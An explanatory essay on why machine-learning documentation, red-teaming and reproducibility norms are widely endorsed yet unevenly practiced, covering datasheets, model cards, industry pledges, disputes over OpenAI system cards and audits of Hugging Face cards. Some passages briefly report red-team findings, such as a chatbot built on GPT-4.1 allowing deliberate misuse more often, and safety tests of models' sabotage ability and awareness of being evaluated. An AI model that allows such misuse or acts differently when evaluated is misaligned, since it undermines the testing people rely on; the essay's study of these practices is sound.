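# Why safety documentation norms in machine learning are widely endorsed and unevenly practiced

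## The practices: documentation, red-teaming and reproducibility

Machine learning developers fit a mathematical model to a large collection of examples, called the training data, rather than writing a program's rules by hand. The model's behavior depends on what the examples contained and how the model was fitted to them. A hospital or employer that uses the finished model usually had no part in either and can learn little about them by inspecting the model, so it relies on what the developer discloses.

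Over roughly the past decade, people in machine learning have come to agree that developers owe others documentation, red-teaming and reproducibility. Documentation is a written account of what a dataset or model is, what it is for and where it fails. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers find the weaknesses before others do. Reproducibility means that other researchers can obtain a paper's results from what its authors have released. Each is now a norm, meaning a rule that people in a group expect each other to follow and think they ought to follow.

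### Datasheets and model cards

Before 2018 the field had no standard form for describing a dataset or a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed one from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They argued that a biased dataset can spoil a machine-learning system just as a faulty capacitor can spoil a circuit. Their recent examples were three commercial programs that classified faces by gender, which were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women, and an automated hiring system that Amazon had dropped because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

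The datasheet has seven groups of questions, which follow the life of a dataset. Motivation covers why the creators made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. Composition covers what each entry represents, how many entries there are, what is missing or wrong, and whether anyone could identify individual people from the data. Collection process covers how the creators got the data, what they paid the workers who gathered it, and whether the people it describes knew and consented. The remaining groups are preprocessing (what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw version), uses (including tasks nobody should use the data for), distribution (licenses, fees, export controls) and maintenance (who looks after the dataset and corrects its errors).

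Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their datasheet with product teams at two large American technology companies and revised it in response. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers removed that section and spread the questions across the stages where they arise. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no. They did not want software to fill in the datasheet, because the exercise was meant to make creators think about their choices while they could still change them.

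The companion form for trained models, the model card, followed in October 2018. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, complained that systematic errors in face recognition, criminal-justice software and comment filters had become known only after the models were in use and the people affected had spoken up. They wanted every released model to come with a card of one or two pages, organized under nine headings.

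| Heading | Question the developer answers |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Who built the model, when, which version and type is it, and under what license? |
| Intended Use | What is the model for, who should use it, and which uses are out of scope? |
| Factors | Across which groups of people, instruments and surroundings might performance vary, and which of these did the developer test? |
| Metrics | Which measures of performance did the developer choose, why, and how uncertain are they? |
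| Evaluation Data | On which datasets did the developer test the model, and why those? |
| Training Data | What did the model learn from or, if that is secret, how did the data divide among groups? |
| Quantitative Analyses | How well does the model do on each factor, and on combinations such as age and gender? |
| Ethical Considerations | Does the model use sensitive data or bear on health or safety, and what did the developer do about the risks? |
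| Caveats and Recommendations | What remains untested, and what else should users know? |

Most of what is new in model cards is in the factors and the quantitative analyses. A single accuracy figure can hide a group for which a model works badly, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for results broken down by group. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed that when the program judged someone to be smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other people.

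"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives developers a good deal of discretion. It accepts that a company might be unable to describe proprietary training data, and it does not require developers to disclose trade secrets under "Model Details". It also includes no process for checking cards, so a careless developer can fill in all nine headings. According to the paper, a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and it recommends outside audits as a separate safeguard.

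### From model cards to system cards

Models are seldom used alone. The same image classifier may help one product remove harmful posts and help another choose what to recommend, but a model card for the classifier doesn't describe how each product uses its output. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gave this as the reason for a new kind of document, the system card. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) says a system card should describe the parts of a system, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data, including protected information. Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram orders the posts in a user's feed, and the company hoped non-experts would understand it.

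The name soon came to mean a safety report instead. In the system card at the end of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described the model's failings and its capacity to give dangerous advice, then the tests and safeguards the company had prepared, and conceded that these safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic still use the term this way. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of the model's safeguards, honesty, ability to commit sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers an image generator that can search the web, along with its layers of protection.

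A model card is a short, structured account of one trained model, for people who are deciding whether to use it. A system card is a developer's longer report on a deployed system, including its safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The terms are used loosely, and the follow-up review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls the next system card a "200+ page model card".

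### Red-teaming

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Mitchell and colleagues had already listed "adversarial testing", by both technical and non-technical people, among the checks that should supplement a model card. The demand became prominent in July 2023, when the US government put red-teaming first among the safety commitments it obtained from AI companies. Most of the harms it wanted tested were graver than the unequal error rates that motivated the model card. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, the ability of models to copy themselves and, last, bias and discrimination. It does not define red-teaming. A law firm's summary for clients, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces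 Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), defines it as testing a system with adversarial techniques meant to exploit its deficiencies. That definition does not specify who should test, for how long or what they should report, and developers have made very different choices.

### Reproducibility checklists

The demand for reproducibility came from the organizers of scientific conferences, and the harm at issue was to science itself. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, introduced in 2019. Researchers had found that new methods were often no better than old ones that had been tuned more thoroughly. Papers left out details of training, authors withheld code, and some claimed more than their experiments could support. NeurIPS responded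 with a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results, and a checklist that authors completed at submission, which covered items such as how they split their data between training and testing. The checklist was modeled on those in other fields. Boeing introduced pre-flight checklists in 1935 after a prototype crashed, surgeons use them to prevent oversights, and the journal *Nature* had one for the life sciences. The conference expected code only for accepted papers, only by the deadline for the final version, and did not make it compulsory.

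### How endorsement spread

Endorsing a practice means saying, in a paper, a pledge or a published policy, that people ought to follow it. These norms were endorsed early. Within two years of the first draft of their datasheets paper, Gebru and colleagues reported that product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets. In 2022 the *Model Card Guidebook* from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, described model cards as standard practice at many large organizations, and Meta called them "a broadly accepted standard". By late 2025 other works had cited the datasheet and model card papers more than 2,000 times each, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025). Citations are weak evidence of approval, since authors also cite work they criticize or have barely read. But explicit support has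 continued too, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) flatly recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet.

Governments became involved in 2023. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments from the White House (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). In the first, they promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases within scope. In the sixth, they promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

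The July pledges covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and allowed companies to withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities that they could not responsibly publish. A second group of companies made similar pledges in September, but the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied these to any model that surpassed the pledging company's own most advanced one. Neither round created a legal duty. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the July pledges called for some third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

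At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the number of signatories rose to sixteen. All seven companies from July 2023 signed, along with firms from China, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which describes red-teaming and public reporting as "current best practices" that the signatories would implement. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating which risks it would regard as intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the company's own threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories could again withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the public benefit of releasing it.

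Company representatives welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. An Amazon executive called them in many ways the culmination of "a multi-year effort to establish global norms", and a safety adviser to xAI took them as proof that the major companies agreed on basic standards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's pledge page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Legislators have since made parts of the pledges legally binding. The European Union's AI Act has required technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers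 to publish safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model.

### Who does the work and who benefits

A datasheet for a set of photographs and a test of whether a chatbot will help build a weapon are technically very different. They belong in one study because the producer of the dataset, model or paper does the work, while other people get most of the benefit. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality and expect people to supply too little of anything that has one.

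The early proposals acknowledged that documentation burdens the people who produce it, while many of the benefits go to others. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets would "necessarily impose overhead on dataset creators", would always take time, and might expose an organization to legal risk or leak its secrets. They weighed these burdens against benefits to "the machine learning community". Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to help policymakers, companies choosing software and individuals seeking a remedy for a harmful decision, few of whom will write one. Red-teaming costs the developer money and may cause a delay, while many of the people it protects are strangers. An author who tidies up code for release mainly saves time for other researchers, some of them rivals.

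Producers do benefit from these practices. A good card may attract users who are comparing models, a datasheet reduces questions from colleagues, and the companies at the White House accepted that robust red-teaming is essential to successful products. How far these benefits make up for the work depends on the producer. A frontier developer can assign a team to a system card, but a graduate student who uploads a model has to write its card alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaGAI* that Hugging Face and similar sites now host more than two million models and datasets, many from small developers who lack the capacity for rigorous documentation.

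Researchers, conference organizers, companies and governments have repeatedly and publicly endorsed these practices. But many models, datasets and papers omit them or follow them only superficially, including some from people and organizations that endorsed the practices.

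## What it means to endorse a norm and not practice it

People often break rules they sincerely approve of. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri imagines a country where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. A person's disapproval of bribes there is a poor predictor of whether they will pay one. Her account of why this happens also applies to model cards.

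### When people follow a norm

According to Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a social norm on the condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others think they ought to follow it. She calls the first kind of belief "empirical expectations" and the second "normative expectations".

Bicchieri gives her full definition in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it there, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them. Bicchieri calls everyone with this conditional preference a conditional follower. The population follows the norm only if enough conditional followers believe that their conditions are met, so a rule can be a social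 norm in a population that doesn't follow it. She adds that a new norm may have far fewer conditional followers than an old one.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Suppose two rival developers are each deciding whether to publish their safety results. The payoffs below come from her example of a prisoner's dilemma, and the last two columns show how two kinds of developer would rank the outcomes.

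| Outcome | Payoff to this developer | Rank if narrowly self-interested | Rank if a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Only the rival publishes | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Neither publishes | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Only this developer publishes | 0 | 4th | 4th |

A self-interested developer does better by withholding safety documentation, whatever its rival does. A norm follower prefers to do what its rival does, whether that is publishing or withholding. If both developers are norm followers, there are two stable outcomes, one where both publish and one where both withhold. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

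Developers can keep approving of a norm after they stop following it. If they come to believe that their rivals have stopped publishing full results, they lose their reason to publish their own, but they can still believe that everyone ought to, and say so in surveys and at summits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* summarizes Bicchieri's view that people's behavior agrees with their normative beliefs only when they prefer to conform if others do and also believe that others will.

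Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) tested whether people are influenced more by what they expect others to do or by what they believe others think is right when the two conflict. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say, and varied what the deciding players believed about other deciders. Beliefs about what others did predicted the players' choices, and after controlling for these, the researchers found that beliefs about what others thought right made no significant difference. Splitting money in a laboratory differs greatly from launching a product, but the result suggests that more endorsement won't do much on its own if developers can see that their rivals aren't complying.

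Approval also survives where compliance is hard to see. Some people comply only because they fear sanctions, and Bicchieri points out that they will deviate when they can hide it, so a norm can have strong public support and a good deal of private deviance. Anyone can check whether a model has a card, but outsiders can't easily check how much red-teaming lies behind a sentence in it. (The reverse also happens, and people keep up a norm that most of them privately dislike because each thinks the others support it.)

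Finally, people can avoid a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and earn a favor in return. They recognized the rule of reciprocity but avoided situations where it applied. She writes that other people negotiate the meaning of the situation. Developers do something similar when they argue that a release isn't the kind that needs a card.

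Bicchieri's theory is about individuals, whereas a company's decision to publish involves many people. But the theory doesn't require anyone to weigh these expectations consciously. She offers it as a reconstruction that should predict behavior, and it predicts that people will comply less when they stop expecting others to comply, even if nobody changes their mind about the rule.

### Kinds of endorsement and levels of enactment

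Endorsement can be a private attitude, a citation, a public pledge or an adopted policy. A private attitude is what someone would say in an anonymous survey. A citation is the weakest of the four. A company that makes a pledge tells other people what to expect of it, which can change their behavior whatever its executives privately think. A policy is part of an organization's own procedures, and staff can point to it when a launch date is close. One example of a policy is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which explains how the company's safety practices align with Californian and European law.

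Individuals and their organizations do not always endorse the same norms. A researcher may favor datasheets but work for a company that has no policy on them, and a company may sign a pledge that few of its engineers have read. So it makes little sense to subtract the share of company releases that have cards from the share of academics who approve of cards, because the two figures describe different people.

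Enactment means carrying out the practice on a particular model, dataset or paper, and it comes in degrees.

| Level | What a reader finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No document |
| Late | No document by the deadline, but one afterwards |
| Empty template | The standard headings, with blanks or stock phrases under them |
| Partial content | Some of what the norm asks for, such as test scores but no limitations |
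| Full content | Everything the norm asks for, about the version that the developer released |

Unlike lateness, the other levels mostly describe a card's content, so an auditor should record both when the card was published and what it contains. A full card published a month late doesn't help a hospital that adopted the model in the first week, but it is much more useful to later users than a template published on time.

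The line between partial and full content is a matter of judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests for disallowed content, hallucinations, resistance to attacks and misbehavior by coding agents, among much else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had just read two of Anthropic's much longer cards, called it "stingy" and "more pro forma" in *GPT 5.5*. An auditor checking it against a list of required headings might still have judged it complete.

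### Cases that look like a gap

A missing model card doesn't always mean that a developer has failed to practice a norm it endorses. A developer that thinks model cards are a waste of time, and says so, has rejected the norm. Critics may think the developer is wrong, but its conduct is consistent with its stated view.

Some developers who endorse a documentation norm can't fully follow it. Someone who adapts a model that another company trained on secret data can't describe that data in the model card, but can still state what the adapted model is for and how well it did in tests. There is also no sharp line between being unable to document a model and being unwilling to spend a week on it, and an audit of published documents can't distinguish the two.

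A developer may also do the work and keep the results private, as some Chinese companies reportedly do with safety tests. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a company has done the work. It may comply with a norm of red-teaming but not with a norm of publishing what the red team found.

A developer can also follow a norm fully without achieving its purpose. If developers published a complete model card for every model but no buyer ever read one, they would be practicing the norm they endorse, and buyers would be no better informed. Scholars of organizations call this means-ends decoupling and distinguish it from policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out.

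### A simple measure

A simple measure of the gap between endorsement and practice is the share of releases whose developers endorse a norm, minus the share that meet it at a stated level by a stated deadline. In the ten invented releases below, the norm is that every model should have a model card. Some developers have endorsed it only in general terms, while others have signed a pledge that covers models more powerful than any on the market.

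| Release | Developer says models should have cards | Pledge covers this release | Content of card | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Full | Release day |
| B | Yes | Yes | Full | Release day |
| C | Yes | Yes | Full | 30 days later |
| D | Yes | No | Partial | Release day |
| E | Yes | No | Partial | Release day |
| F | Yes | No | Empty template | Release day |
| G | Yes | No | No card | Never |
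| H | Yes | No | No card | Never |
| I | No | No | Partial | Release day |
| J | No | No | No card | Never |

Eight of the ten developers endorse the norm, but the size of the gap depends on what the auditor decides to count.

| Releases counted | Level required | Deadline | Endorsing | Enacting | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Any document | Release day | 80% | 60% | 20 |
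| All ten | At least partial content | Release day | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| All ten | Full content | Release day | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| All ten | Full content | 60 days | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| The eight from endorsing developers | Full content | Release day | 100% | 25% | 75 |
| The three under the pledge | Full content | Release day | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| The three under the pledge | Full content | 60 days | 100% | 100% | 0 |

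For the same ten releases, the gap between endorsement and practice can range from 0 to 75 percentage points, depending on how it is measured. A company spokesperson could truthfully report that every model under the pledge has a full card, even though three-quarters of the developers who endorse cards failed to publish a full one on time.

Subtracting the share who enacted the norm from the share who endorsed it can also understate how many endorsed it without enacting it. If the auditor asks for at least partial content on release day, the gap across all ten releases is 30 points, but the developers of four releases (C, F, G and H), or 40%, endorsed the norm and fell short. The gap is smaller because the developer of release I published a partial card without endorsing the norm, which offsets one of those four. Where auditors can match each release to its developer's statements, they should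 report the share who endorsed the norm without enacting it, as well as the gap.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

Disputes over releases are often about which ones a documentation norm covers. Before a summit in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaffirmed the company's earlier pledges and listed "transparent reporting" among its safety efforts. That month the company also published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*. In April it released without a system card GPT-4.1, a family of models that it promoted for coding and following instructions. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card.

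CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, a spokesperson pointed to two texts. One was the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which focuses on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address. The other was OpenAI's 2023 blog post *Moving AI governance forward*, which reproduces the White House pledges, which are limited to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier".

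Under that wording, OpenAI had a good case that GPT-4.1 was outside the pledge's scope. OpenAI reported in its launch post that the model set a record of 72.0% on a test of understanding long videos, but one record doesn't make a model more powerful overall than every other. If the norm is the pledge, there was no gap between what OpenAI endorsed and what it did with GPT-4.1.

The critics had a broader norm in mind, that a developer publishes a safety report with each major model, and OpenAI did not follow it for GPT-4.1. They had reason to expect a report because, as CyberScoop noted, OpenAI's earlier fine-tuned models had come with them. In Bicchieri's terms, this was an empirical expectation, formed by watching what the company did, but OpenAI answered by citing the text of its commitments.

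There was also some evidence that a report would have been useful. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, built a financial-advice chatbot on GPT-4.1, using the same instructions it had used to test the older GPT-4o, including 11 security rules. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, it found GPT-4.1 three times more likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. New instructions based on OpenAI's guidance worked better but took four to five hours to get right. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and reusing old instructions puts the new model at a disadvantage. But many customers would reuse theirs, and Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI said OpenAI should have expected this because it had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o.

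Under the White House pledge, a company whose models are always second best never has to report on any of them. Under the September 2023 version, which compares each company's models with its own earlier ones, the same company would have to report every time it improved on them. Two companies that had both pledged to report on their most powerful models could release equally capable models on the same day, and only one would have to report publicly.

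Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. Adler thought it was better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but that the company should be clearer that it had backed off. This also shows a weakness in using the gap between endorsement and practice as a measure, because a company can close the gap by withdrawing its endorsement as well as by starting to publish, even if it does no more testing.

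### GPT-5.4 Pro and the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for difficult tasks. This time the company could hardly claim that the model wasn't at the frontier, since its *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5.4 as "a single frontier model". But it was unclear whether one system card covered both versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) doesn't mention Pro, although the company added an appendix on a smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, twelve days later.

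In an online post, *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro. They thought it was probably the best system in the world for many tasks that bear on catastrophic risk, including biological research. It scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They had found the problem by accident with an earlier model, when they mistakenly ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and spent $6,000. Pro did noticeably better, and they could find no safety results from OpenAI to compare with their own. They considered it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro would cause a catastrophe, but thought its release set a bad precedent and left researchers with a false picture of current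 risks.

In the comments, one reader replied that Pro was probably GPT-5.4 Thinking with scaffolding (extra software that runs the model several times and selects the best answer), not a separate model. On this view, if OpenAI's tests show that the model is safe even when a malicious user builds scaffolding around it, they also show that OpenAI's own scaffolding is safe. The reader added that outsiders could get fairly close to Pro by asking Thinking the same question many times and having a model choose among the answers.

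Commenters also found precedents. OpenAI had referred users of an earlier system, o3-pro, to the card for o3 because both used the same underlying model. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called its safety results for the thinking model "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and gave this as its reason for not rerunning those tests. People had made the same complaint when o3-pro came out. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued then that a system card, as its name suggests, should cover more than the model, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment it should say so. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own results in the charts.

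Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post and apologized for not searching harder, but they stood by their recommendation that outside teams test such systems themselves. They pointed out that OpenAI had run its biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, because the extra computation can raise scores and the model was already near the company's threshold for high risk. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro had needed or received the same testing. Another commenter agreed that tests should measure the system. A third asked for clearer wording, since "no system card" could suggest that GPT-5.4 had none, and the post's summary now specifies that the card is for Thinking only.

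Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a release. Counting underlying models gives one release with a detailed card, while counting products gives two, and Pro had its own price and benchmark scores in the launch announcement. OpenAI's terminology supports counting products. In the card for its openly downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI said it called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around those models. That implies that a system card should cover the system OpenAI sells.

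Separate results for Pro might not have changed much in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as highly capable in those areas, with safeguards to match. They could have mattered more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out high capability based on tests of Thinking. Thinking appears to be well below the threshold for high capability there, since it solved only about 4% of a set of problems that had each delayed OpenAI's researchers by at least a day. But scaffolding is apparently what distinguishes Pro from Thinking, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that different scaffolding could bring out behavior its tests had not found.

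GPT-5.4 Pro is best described as having partial content. Tests of the same underlying model are evidence about it, but a reader of the card couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought they were sufficient. One sentence would have been enough to clarify this, and OpenAI included one seven weeks later in the card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said there that it generally treats the results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and that it tests Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed addenda for individual variants, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra attached to the card for GPT-6 Astra.

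## Documentation of openly shared models and datasets

Documentation for openly shared models is public, so anyone can check it. Hugging Face gives every model and dataset its own page, which displays the project's README file (an introductory text) as a "model card" or "dataset card". The company offers templates and lessons on writing cards, but people can publish a model with any README or none. Researchers have run release audits on the site, checking published models or datasets against a list of what developers should disclose. These audits measure only how developers document their work, not whether they endorse the norm. Hugging Face endorses cards, but many of the people who upload models have never expressed a view on them.

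### How many models have a card

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, collected every card on the site in July 2022. Of 55,280 models, 21,902 had a non-empty card, as did 1,925 of 6,758 datasets. Three later audits found cards on a growing share of models. Their counts date from October 2022 (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024, *What's documented in AI?*), July 2024 (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *RiskRAG*), and about a year later (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*).

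| Date | Models on the site | Share with a card | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 55,280 | 39.6% | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 42.8% | Liang and colleagues |
| July 2024 | About 750,000 | 60% | Rao and colleagues |
| 2025 | 1.86 million | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |

The site grew so fast that the number of models without a card still rose, from about 33,000 to about 610,000. Many models on the site are fine-tuned, meaning that they are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. Laufer and colleagues found that the cards for fine-tuned models tended to be shorter than the cards for the models they were built from, and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so the higher share of models with cards doesn't mean that developers are writing more. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

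### What the cards of 2022 contained

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had two team members read a random sample of 378 model cards and match each section to the headings proposed by Mitchell and colleagues. Almost all the cards (93.7%) had a section on model details, and just over half had sections on training data and intended use. Many of these sections were empty, including the intended use section in 31% of all cards, or more than half of those that had one. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. One of the cards without this section was for a model that generated tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president.

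Liang and colleagues covered far more model cards in less depth. They used software to search all 32,111 cards for words that indicate each section, then compared the full set with the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | Top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
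| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Fewer than half of the models had a card, so only about 7.5% of all models on the site had a section on limitations. Sections on environmental impact were rarer still, and in 542 of the 639 cards that had one, the text matched what Hugging Face's model-building tools insert automatically. The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while every other section except environmental impact was becoming less common.

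The evaluation sections also lacked results broken down by group, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted most. Developers tended to report one score for a whole test dataset.

The two audits differ widely on how many developers discussed what might go wrong (0.3% against 17.4%), mainly because they counted different things. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues looked for sections on ethics and caveats, while Liang and colleagues accepted any section on limitations, including a note on the longest text a model can process. Both found that developers usually described how they had built a model and seldom described where it fails. (Hugging Face's own user study found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write.)

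Dataset cards were similarly uneven. In a sample of 321, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the sections describing the data and its structure had content, but only 17% of those on how the dataset was created and 9% of those on considerations for using it did. Gebru and colleagues had wanted creators to say who gathered the data and how much those people were paid, but only 12% of the cards identified the annotators, the people who label the examples a model learns from.

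### Labels, templates and copied text

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested whether READMEs labeled as model cards are better than those that aren't. They collected documentation for 132 models: 50 popular ones on Hugging Face, 28 from companies, 24 on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had chosen to write model cards, and 30 on GitHub whose documentation never mentions model cards. One researcher answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the documentation explained when not to use the model. The questions covered only whether information was present, not whether it was correct or detailed.

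On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. About 44% simply stated that the model implemented a linked academic paper, and Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards on the developers' behalf. The companies and the GitHub developers who had chosen to write model cards did better, especially on out-of-scope uses and evaluation results. Even so, fewer than 10% of all the documents explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems or gave measurements to support their claims about those problems.

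Some cards in the sample were good. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, warned that the model might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and anything in a dark photograph. A Salesforce card, by contrast, addressed ethics by saying the company had left out demographic data to try to avoid bias. An auditor using yes-or-no questions would give both companies credit for covering the topic.

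Bhat and colleagues concluded that Hugging Face's promotion of model cards had been ineffective. Their comparison supports the narrower conclusion that the label and an optional template did little on their own. It can't show how much the template helps developers who choose to use it, because those developers may already have been more careful.

The evidence that templates help is somewhat stronger for dataset cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) compared cards on Hugging Face, which suggests five sections, with the documentation of dataset projects on GitHub, which has no such template. A section on the structure of the data appeared in 34% of the Hugging Face cards and 9% of the GitHub files, and a section on limitations and biases appeared in 8% and 2%. The template may have helped most with the structure section, which takes the least reflection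 to write. However, the GitHub projects accompanied research papers, and their developers devoted more space to experiments and setup instructions, so the template may not account for the whole difference.

Templates and copying can also make documentation look more thorough than it is. Of the 450,000 cards that Rao and colleagues analyzed, 14% mentioned risks, but 96% of those used text identical to that in an initial set of 2,672 cards. Only about 0.6% of all cards therefore had distinct discussions of risk. Copying is sometimes reasonable, since a fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's biases. But further training can introduce new problems or weaken safeguards, and a warning copied from the parent's card won't cover those changes.

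### Counting datasets or counting downloads

The documentation gap looks much smaller when measured by downloads instead of datasets. In March 2023, Yang and colleagues found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, and 7,433 of them (30.9%) had a dataset card with some content. Those datasets accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. On average, a dataset with a card had about 42 times as many downloads as one without.

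Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five suggested sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

Only 30.9 percent of datasets have a card, but those datasets account for 95 percent of downloads. The gap between endorsement and practice is therefore much smaller when datasets are weighted by downloads.

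The same calculation gives only rough figures for complete cards. Only 8% of the 7,433 cards had anything in the section on limitations and biases, so at most 8% were complete, which is about 2.5% of all datasets. The 82 most popular datasets accounted for 80% of downloads. If 86% of those downloads were of datasets with complete cards, complete cards covered at least 69% of all downloads. The figure would be lower if the incomplete cards belonged to the most popular datasets.

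| What the auditor requires | Gap, counting datasets | Gap, counting downloads |
|---|---|---|
| A card with any content | 69 points | 5 points |
| All five sections filled in | At least 97 points | About 31 points |

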